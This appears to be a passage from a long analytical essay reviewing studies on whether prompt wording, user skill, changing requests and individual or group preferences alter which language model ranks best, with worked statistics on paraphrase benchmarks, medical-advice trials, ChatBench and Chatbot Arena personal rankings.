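Two models are more likely to swap ranks when the gap between their scores is small compared with the effect of the wording. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 averaged 82.6% under the LLM judge and Mistral's small model averaged 83.5%, and each varied by about one point across templates. If the templates affected the two models independently, Llama would score higher on about a quarter of them. Gemma-2, at 90.3%, was more than four points ahead of Qwen2, the next best of the open models, and both varied by only about half a point, so they should practically never swap.

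A larger set of models shows the same pattern. In *MÖVE*, a German benchmark for public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise EU legal documents using three prompts. Across the prompts, a typical model's score varied by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by up to seven places, mainly in the middle of the ranking, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 can be worth several places. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart, even though each prompt was more specific than the last and not just a neutral rewording.

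### Rewriting the questions themselves

Hua and colleagues changed the text around each question, but in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions themselves. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, kept the answer format the same, and tested 34 models.

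Most models scored lower on the paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. This may be because the original questions were in the models' training data, which Lunardi and colleagues suggest but don't establish. The rankings changed much less, with Kendall's rank correlation between the original and paraphrased rankings above 0.9 on every benchmark.

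That result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about the level of guessing, to 87%, and many pairs were therefore too far apart to change order. The paraphrased ranking also used each model's median score over 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings, which averages out the effect of any particular wording. The study therefore shows that the original questions rank models much as a mixture of paraphrases would, but not that any two wordings would produce rankings this similar. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so about 28 pairs could change order even at a correlation of 0.9.

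In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that a single small change to the prompts altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, however small. Paraphrasing the questions changed the order less than adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84 to 0.89 after paraphrasing and 0.63 to 0.67 after the formatting changes.

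In their accuracy figures, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the paraphrases changed the order of only one pair of models. With the original questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4% and Llama 3.1 70B 64.7%, the smallest gap between any two neighbours in the ranking. All three kinds of paraphrase put Llama 3.1 ahead by 1 to 1.5 points. Quotation marks had a larger effect, cutting Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0%, below that of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of that loss may again come from scoring, since the software accepted an answer only if the model put it in a specially marked field.

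### Cases in which the order changed

Scoring methods can't explain all the changes in model rankings. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 neutral prompt formats. The rankings varied substantially between formats on most of the five datasets, and models' failures to follow the answer instructions didn't account for the variation.

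Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, also left little room for scoring errors by requiring models to answer TRUE or FALSE. They asked nine models whether 50 mathematical theorems were true, using the original form and several rewordings of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of the rewordings that reversed a comparison, such as "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", while GPT-4o failed on none. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime", GPT-4o failed on 10% and Sonnet on 6%.

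This ranking reversal is fragile because the counts are small. The totals imply that 16.7% was two of 12 statements, and that the other comparison was five errors against three out of 50. Thomas and Thomas treat such reversals as a qualitative signal, not a precise ordering.

There is firmer evidence that some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. Of the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 42% wrong in at least one rewording, compared with 5% for DeepSeek V3. Testing only the original wording would have missed this difference, but it wouldn't have put the two models in the wrong order, because Haiku also had the lowest overall accuracy of the nine models and DeepSeek had the joint highest.

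Thomas and Thomas checked one group of 15 paraphrases and found that seven had changed the meaning. For example, one theorem was that if a number divides two others, it divides their sum. In the paraphrase, this became a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. A model that correctly answered FALSE lost a mark. Thomas and Thomas also found four faulty paraphrases among 129 groups of questions in an existing benchmark, MathCheck. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models. Before the correction, each model was about one question ahead of the next.

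*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) reports the most extreme reordering. It tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare them, on 11 tasks with about 40 short instructions per task. Any of the six could rank first, including the one that ranked last with the default instructions, but only if it used its best instruction for each task while the other models used their worst. When the other models used the default instructions, a model called bge-large rose only from fifth place to third with its best ones.

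That experiment mainly shows how much someone could manipulate a ranking by choosing prompts. The models received different instructions, so it doesn't represent users wording the same request in different ways. Choosing a separate prompt for each model can still be reasonable. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that a developer building a product may want to compare models using the best prompt for each, since they can tune the prompt for whichever model scores best.

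### What neutral wording can explain

Most of the credible reversals are between models that already had similar scores, so picking the wrong one makes little difference to accuracy. Someone who picked the wrong Llama model based on the original questions would lose about a point of accuracy on the paraphrased ones.

Typing errors can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open models by 7 to 9.3 points but left their order the same. A careless typist may therefore get worse answers than a careful one, which supports the weak claim that results vary with the user. Both would still do best with the same model, so the finding doesn't support the middle claim.

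This evidence has gaps. Language models wrote most of the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions more uniform and easier to answer than people's own wording. Most of the benchmarks also have one correct answer per question, and rankings may be less stable on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent creatures, found rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.97 across six wordings, with a median of 0.75. But each model gave only ten replies per wording, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

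Even so, neutral rewording is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the coding experiment. Those differences more likely come from what users add to their prompts and the standards they use to judge the replies.

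## How much of a result comes from the user rather than the model?

The coding experiment measured preferences. Other experiments gave people a model and a task with a known answer, then measured how well they did, which shows the user's effect on results more directly. These experiments strongly support the weak claim, that one model can give different users different results. They offer much less support for the middle claim, because the gaps between models grew or shrank when real people used them, but no study clearly shows a different model coming out ahead.

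### Better prompts for a better image model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to one of OpenAI's image generators. Each person received one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, to the newer DALL-E 3, or to a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without telling the user. The generators kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture.

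To score an attempt, software turned the target and the new image into lists of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so the researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the scores. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a small lead of about 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random attempt with DALL-E 3 would beat a random attempt with DALL-E 2 only about 55% of the time.

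The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew as they went on. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups' prompts, which suggests that the extra words were mostly description. Part of the lead might therefore have come from the prompts. To find out how much, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the change in similarity relative to DALL-E 2 with the prompts people wrote for it.

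| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produces 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%. The researchers attribute this part to the model and the remaining 49% to people adapting their prompts. The p-value for the prompting effect, 0.024, implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, so the prompts' true share could be far from half.

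The split also depends on which change is counted first. On DALL-E 2, the new prompts did only 0.0020 better than the old ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. If that step is counted first and the switch to DALL-E 3 second, the prompts account for 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. More than a third of the gain appears only when the better prompts are used with the better model, and each calculation assigns that part to whichever change it counts second. Jahani and colleagues counted the model first, which matches what happens when a company upgrades its product and users then adjust to it, but the claim that half the gain comes from the user is true only for that order.

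DALL-E 3 was ahead with both sets of prompts. Weaker performers gained more from the upgrade than stronger ones, but DALL-E 3 was still ahead for both groups in the regression estimates.

Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the person had asked for. Rewriting usually helped GPT-5.1 in the coding experiment, but the rewriting model had a description of what the user wanted. In the image experiment, GPT-4 had only the prompt, and a more detailed picture didn't help someone who was trying to copy a particular one.

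### A formula for skill and effort

Jahani and colleagues also describe the user's contribution with a simple formula:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Q is the quality of the result, θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. Capacity and skill lie between 0 and 1. Quality starts at 0 with no effort and approaches 1, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before. Effort has a cost of k per unit, and the user picks the amount that makes Q − kx as large as possible. As long as θs is greater than k, the best choice is

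x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

and the resulting quality is 1 − k/(θs).

For example, suppose a user has skill 0.5 and an effort cost of 0.1. With a model of capacity 0.3, the user's best effort is 2.70, which gives a quality of 0.333. If capacity rises to 0.5 and effort stays the same, quality rises to 0.491. If the user also increases effort to 3.67, quality reaches 0.600. The total gain is 0.267, of which 0.158 (59%) comes from the model and 0.109 (41%) from the extra effort.

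The paper states that effort rises as models improve, but in this formula that holds only while θs is below e times k. In the example, that limit is 0.272, which the user reaches when the model's capacity is about 0.54. Above that capacity, the user's best effort falls as the model improves, from 3.66 at a capacity of 0.6 to 3.22 at a capacity of 1. Quality still rises over that range, from 0.667 to 0.800, because the better model adds 0.173 and the user's reduced effort subtracts 0.040.

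This affects the paper's prediction that skilled users gain more than others from adapting their prompts. Jahani and colleagues derive it for small k, where effort falls and prompting contributes negatively. In that range, greater skill only makes the loss smaller. In the experiment, the gain from adapting did not clearly differ by skill. The formula is best read as an illustration of how the split works, since the replay results don't depend on it.

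The formula illustrates the weak claim clearly. With the first model, a user of skill 1 reaches a quality of 0.667 and a user of skill 0.5 reaches 0.333. With the better model, they reach 0.800 and 0.600, so the gap narrows from 0.333 to 0.200. But the formula can't produce a ranking reversal, because it describes each model by a single capacity, and a higher capacity gives every user a better result. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it can't represent a model that suits one person better than another.

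### Medical advice with and without a person

The user's effect was much larger in a University of Oxford medical trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and gave them written scenarios describing symptoms they might have at home. The ten scenarios covered conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. Each person had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

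The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

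Scores on exam-style benchmarks poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60% on 236 questions about the same medical conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer.

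Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the trial: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." This fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits the results for level of care less well, because the models were wrong over 40% of the time even when given the full scenario.

### Where the information was lost

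Bean and colleagues checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation. This can separate what went wrong before the model's answer from what went wrong after it.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |
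| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Scores were about 26 percentage points lower in the conversation than with the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who alone had said that the headache began suddenly, to seek emergency care. The two messages were therefore not quite neutral paraphrases.

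At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were on the doctors' lists. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The scoring may exaggerate this loss a little. It counted an answer as correct if it contained any relevant condition and did not penalize wrong guesses, so people who named fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right.

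Llama 3 did best at naming conditions on its own, Command R+ most often mentioned a relevant condition in conversation, and GPT-4o's users did best at naming relevant conditions themselves. The trial shows that Llama 3's lead over GPT-4o did not carry over to users. It does not show that GPT-4o overtook Llama 3, because the intervals for their users overlap heavily. The differences in what the models mentioned are also within the margin of error.

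The models' scores for the level of care differed by up to 16 points when the models worked alone, but the differences almost vanished when people used them. The published test statistics imply that each group of users scored within about two points of the control group, so no two of these groups can have been more than about four points apart. The models' own scores on the full scenarios would have been little help in choosing between them for public use.

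### Later medical trials

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones might get more information from the same users. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to reduce the first loss. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five medical chatbots based on Google's Gemini. In the basic version, users decided what to say. The other four questioned users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these asked doctors' standard questions, and two chose their own.

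Breda and colleagues compared the chatbots' five most likely diagnoses with the diagnoses participants said a health professional had given them. The versions that questioned users were on average 28% more accurate than the basic version. Standard questions led to a correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the chatbot's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Poor results that seem to come from users explaining a problem badly may therefore be due in good part to the chatbot not asking questions.

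Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. But more than half of the loss in that trial came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues didn't study that stage, since they scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and not what people understood from it or did next.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* was a large test of a newer product, but it used 60 written cases and no members of the public. A trial in China is closer to the Oxford trial. According to Veeva's listing, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors. The sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360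 people and completed the trial in July 2025. The trial can show whether a newer model helps the public more, but it can't show whether users change the ranking of models, because it tests only one.

### Why the gap between two models can shrink

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with and without a user. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. The researchers collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of the models to answer these questions. The main study had 650 participants, who earned ten cents for each correct answer and had to write their own messages because the site blocked copying and pasting.

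Some participants went straight to the chatbot, while others first tried each question on their own. The table compares the first group's share of correct answers with the models' own scores when answering in free text.

| Questions | GPT-4o alone | Llama alone | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 85% | 64% | 70% | 62% |
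| College mathematics | 73% | 41% | 52% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 62% | 84% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

On average, GPT-4o's lead shrank from 25 points to 9. Among people who had tried the questions first, it shrank to 5. In one group, GPT-4o still led on every subject in the table, and in the other it led on four and tied on elementary mathematics. The smaller gap could affect a decision, because a company might reasonably accept a loss of five points, but not 25, to use a model small enough to run on a phone.

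Users often asked the question less clearly than the benchmark did, which hurt GPT-4o because it had more correct answers to lose. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which the user answered incorrectly even though GPT-4o alone had been right in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations and no clear answer in 43%, often because the user had asked something slightly different or left out a number. Participants were not allowed to copy the question, which probably made this more common than it would be for a student with a worksheet.

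Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o. With Llama, people did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%. On the moral scenarios, people in the Llama group scored 79% without help, compared with 49% for Llama alone. When they worked with Llama, they scored 72% to 74%, so the users contributed much of that result.

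Some of the narrowing may be luck, because people assigned to GPT-4o scored lower without help than people assigned to Llama (55% versus 58%, averaged over the five subjects). Relative to these unaided scores, GPT-4o added about 12 points more than Llama for people who went straight to the chatbot and 9 more for those who tried the question first. These gaps are larger than the raw gaps of 9 and 5 points, but still well below 25.

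How much users seem to add or take away also depends on how the benchmark is run. GPT-4o scored 74% on elementary mathematics when it had to answer with a single letter, so people using it appeared to improve on the model by 18 points. It scored 99% when it could write out its reasoning, which made the same people appear to lower its score by seven points. Free-text testing came closer to the results with users but was still off by 10 points on average, compared with 21 for single-letter answers.

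### Chatbots that remember their users

In all these experiments, the model received no information about the participants before they wrote to it. Benchmarks are usually stateless too, meaning that every question starts a new session with no history. But a commercial chatbot may store a logged-in user's instructions, personal details and months of earlier conversations, and it can pass some of these to the model along with a new message. Two people can then type the same question and get different answers because the model has received different text. The added text is part of the task framing even though neither person typed it as part of the question.

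The switches that Malaviya and colleagues found suggest that this could also change which model is better, but that experiment used context generated by language models, not taken from users' accounts. A proper test would have the same people ask two chatbots the same questions, both from their own accounts and in empty sessions. They would need to repeat each question because answers vary from run to run. Even then, the comparison would be uneven for someone who has used one chatbot for a year and the other for a day, because only the first would have much history to draw on.

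### Users who change their minds

Benchmarks also present tasks as if users knew what they wanted and said it all at once. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) compared this with users who change course, using software to turn benchmark problems into scripted conversations. The user could add a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after searching for one. Each kind of change occurred twice, which gave conversations of up to seven turns. Every conversation ended at the original problem, so the benchmark's scoring rule still applied.

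On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all nine models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points. GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5%. The table shows the results on 100 document search problems (BrowseComp+) and 100 database query problems (BIRD-SQL).

| Model | Search: one message | Search: changing requests | Database: one message | Database: changing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 65% | 57% | 80% | 71% |
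| Kimi K2.6 | 55% | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| GPT 5.2 | 53% | 50% | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 40% | 75% | 72% |
| Grok 4.20 | 50% | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| GPT 5.1 | 49% | 34% | 72% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 30% | 72% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 15% | 76% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 5% | 61% | 56% |

On the search problems, every model did worse when the user changed their mind, but the ranking stayed almost the same. Only Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.1 swapped places, and they were one problem apart both times. A user would choose the same model for this work whether or not they change their mind.

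The database results look more like ranking reversals. GPT 5.2 was two points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a single message and 11 points behind when the requests changed. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third place to last. But the models that swapped places had been close, and a lead of one or two problems out of 100 is no evidence that a model was better. The firmer finding is that DeepSeek and Gemini scored almost the same on the original problems but were 19 points apart in conversation. The ordinary benchmark missed this difference, which is useful to know for a user who often changes their requests.

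The largest changes came on SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software. Grok 4.20 dropped from 84% to zero, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. That comparison isn't fair, because the researchers limited most models to 100 tool calls per turn, such as searching or editing files, but allowed DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6 200 because they tended to reach the limit. GPT 5.1 also scored zero, and it often used up its calls exploring the code. Grok did have the same limit as GPT 5.2, which fell from 80% to 62%. Grok had initially solved only two more of the 50 problems than GPT 5.2, so a gap again opened between models that had been about equal.

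Switching tasks hurt performance the most. On GSM8K, GPT 5.1 scored 98% with a single message, about 97% after two added or two revised details, and 87% after two switches. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that mentioning a change and then rejecting it could also make a model perform worse, even though the user still wanted what they had first asked for.

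Tack and colleagues note that their simulated users' messages were probably more uniform in style than those of real people. Their results still suggest that users can get better results by restating the complete current request at every turn. When the script did this, GPT 5.5's score on database problems with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, recovering two-thirds of the gap to the 80% it scored with a single message.

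## Do different people prefer different models?

Some of the experiments so far used language models or hired judges in place of users, and the others measured how well people did with a model rather than which model they liked. Votes that people cast on their own questions are more direct evidence of preference. Researchers have used such votes to rank models separately for individual voters and for groups defined by profession, age, ethnicity and politics. These rankings always differ somewhat, but they would differ even if everyone had the same preferences, because each is based on a small share of the votes and is therefore affected by chance.

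### A ranking for each voter

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena voters. They used a public dataset of 33,000 conversations, collected between April and June 2023 and covering 20 models (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). The 115 were those of the dataset's 13,383 users who had cast at least 25 votes. They asked 59 different questions on average, and the most active asked 380.

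The researchers ranked the models for each person in two ways, with a Bradley–Terry model and with Elo ratings. Elo gives every model the same starting rating, here 1,000, and adjusts two ratings after each vote. If models A and B have the ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

and the new rating of A is R(A) + K(S − E). S is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses, and K, here 32, sets the size of the steps. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

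When two models with 1,000 points each are compared, both have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. In a rematch, the first winner's expected score is 0.546, so it would gain 14.5 points with a win or lose 17.5 with a loss. If it loses, it ends on 998.5 and the other model on 1,001.5. Each model has won once, but the later winner ranks higher. The order of results hardly matters over thousands of votes, but it can change the ranking over a few dozen.

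Gârbacea and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each person's ranking and the overall ranking, leaving out models the person had never encountered.

| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Lowest and highest individual correlation | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
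| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

They conclude that many users have "fundamentally different model preferences", and that the overall ranking is misleading for some of them. This would be strong evidence that the better model differs from user to user, but the conclusion depends on each person's ranking accurately reflecting their preferences.

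### How far luck could explain the disagreement

Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes give 118 appearances, or about six for each of the 20 models. Someone with 25 votes saw each model two or three times. If this person would prefer a model half the time, it has a one in four chance of either winning all three of its comparisons or losing all three.

The effect of such noise on a correlation follows a standard formula:

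observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one ranking × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real preferences rather than luck. The overall ranking uses all the votes, so its reliability should be close to 1. If every user had the same preferences, the true correlation would be 1, and an individual reliability of 0.19 would produce an observed correlation of √0.19, or 0.44, which is almost exactly the Elo result. With the same Elo result but an individual reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.61, and users' preferences would differ a good deal.

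A rough calculation suggests that a reliability near 0.19 is plausible. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a score based on n comparisons with evenly matched rivals has an error variance of at least 4/n. That is 0.67 for a user with 59 votes, or about six comparisons per model, and 1.6 for a user with 25 votes, or about two and a half. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, so that a model one standard deviation above average beats an average one 65% of the time. The true variance is then 0.36, and the reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.67) = 0.35 for the first user and 0.18 for the second. If all users had identical preferences, these two users' rankings would correlate with the overall ranking at about 0.59 and 0.43. Ties would lower both figures because a tie provides less information than a clear win. The spread of 0.6 is an assumption, and if it were larger, real differences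 in preference could explain more of the gap between 0.43 and 1. Still, chance could account for most or even all of that gap.

Two simple checks would help show whether users' preferences differ. The first, split-half reliability, divides each person's votes into two random halves, ranks the models from each half and correlates the two rankings. The second simulates each user voting on the same pairs as before, but with win probabilities taken from the overall ranking. If these identical users also produced an average correlation of 0.43, the observed figure would not be evidence that preferences differ. Gârbacea and colleagues report neither check. Their confidence intervals show how precisely 115 users determine the average correlation, and their significance tests assess whether correlations differ from 0, but neither shows whether the correlations are lower than identical preferences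 would produce.

### Why Bradley–Terry gives almost no correlation

Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the much lower Bradley–Terry figure as a sign that this method picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away. But both methods used the same votes, and the Elo result shows that those votes contain a fair amount of the shared ranking. Bradley–Terry recovers almost none of that ranking, so it has probably lost information.

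Bradley–Terry scores are unreliable when there are few votes. If a model has won all three of its comparisons, a score that predicts a 90% chance of winning fits the record well, a score that predicts 99% fits better, and no finite score fits best. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that when two models are compared repeatedly, the estimated gap between them becomes infinite if one wins every time. In practice, software stops at some very large number, so a model that won its only comparison can rank above one that won eight out of ten. Elo doesn't have this problem, because a single vote can move a rating by at most 32 points, which keeps models with few votes near the middle. For example, six straight wins against rivals with 1,000 points would lift a model only to 1,086.

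Extreme scores may not fully explain the average of 0.04. Undefeated models are more often strong than weak, so even these rankings should somewhat resemble the overall one. An average so close to zero may also indicate a fault in the calculation. Either way, it is very little evidence of people's tastes.

Even a reliable low correlation could mean either that a person consistently likes different models from everyone else, or that they see little difference between the replies and vote almost at random. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by splitting each judge's scores into the shared ranking multiplied by that judge's sensitivity to it, plus a remainder for systematic disagreement. The method needs many judgements from each judge, which Arena's data rarely provide. In a larger Arena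 dataset from January 2024, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

Some of the 115 "users" may be more than one person. The description of the dataset, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, counts 13,000 unique internet addresses, which people in one office or household can share. These heavy voters are also under 1% of the total and may be unusual. Some of Gârbacea and colleagues' example questions are riddles, such as whether two pounds of feathers weigh more than one pound of bricks, which suggests that these people were testing the models more than using them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) required only five votes per user from the same data, but only 131 users remained after it also dropped questions that seemed unsuited to personal preference and pairs on which LLM judges largely agreed.

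### Predicting a person's ranking from their questions

If individual rankings were pure noise, nothing about a person would help predict them. Gârbacea and colleagues therefore tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. Users clearly differed in both: one asked mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. Some wrote full, formal sentences and others wrote fragments.

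The researchers described each user with 778 numbers, ten for topics and 768 for style. They trained neural networks on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. The baseline predicted the training group's average ratings for every user. Using topic and style lowered the average error from 0.688 to 0.450 standard deviations for Elo (35%) and from 0.510 to 0.450 for Bradley–Terry (12%).

These figures probably overstate what topic and style can predict. The researchers tried different network designs and kept those with the lowest error on the same 18 users whose results they report, so some of the gain may come from picking a design that happened to suit those users. Testing the chosen designs on a third group of users, kept aside until the end, would have shown how much.

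The baseline also makes the gain look larger because it predicts the mean, while the median gives the smallest average absolute error. The two can differ a lot when a few ratings are extreme. The Elo networks were trained to minimise something close to the absolute error, which pushes predictions towards the median, so they could have beaten the baseline to some extent without learning anything about individual users. Comparing the networks with a median prediction, or with networks trained on shuffled user profiles, would separate this effect from gains that come from learning about users.

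If part of the gain holds up, rankings vary systematically with what people ask and how they write. People might still judge the same replies the same way.

### Professions

Groups cast far more votes than individuals, so chance affects their results less. Gu, Jeong and colleagues analysed 108,176 votes from Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (2026). The voters are Scale AI contributors who use its chat application for their own work and private questions, and sometimes agree to compare two replies. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age is 31 and 89% have a degree.

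Gu and colleagues compared two statistical models of the votes, one that gave each AI model the same strength for everyone and one that also let profession affect the outcome. The second has 209 more adjustable numbers, so it will always fit at least as well. The test statistic for the improvement was 393, whereas it would average 209, with a standard deviation of about 20, if profession made no difference. It was still 305 after accounting for the topic of each prompt. Both values are far higher than chance would normally produce.

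The test shows that an effect exists, but it appears small. Across 108,176 votes, the improvement beyond chance is about what one would see if profession typically shifted a model's chance of winning by two percentage points, or 1.5 points after accounting for topic. Shifts of that size would rarely change which of two models ranks higher unless they were nearly tied. The test also appears to treat all votes as independent, though several votes from one person may reflect that person's taste more than the profession's. Still, people with fewer than 20 votes each cast 95% of the total, so no small group dominates the data.

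About half of the improvement beyond chance remains after controlling for topic. This could be because professions judge replies differently, or because people ask very different questions within the same broad topic. Health, for example, includes both a doctor's question about surgery and a patient's question about sleep. Technology professionals wrote 30% of all the technology questions but 50% of those about managing large server systems.

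The clearest difference between professions is in coding. In 32,535 votes on coding tasks, software engineers gave all four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher scores than other users did. Gu and colleagues conclude that the two groups prefer different model families. The groups' coding tasks probably differed too, so the result is stronger evidence for ranking models separately for engineers than for a difference in taste.

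### Age, ethnicity and politics

The largest study of demographic differences is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. It recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Participants chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once. They then said which model was better, or that the two tied, on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety. They also named an overall winner.

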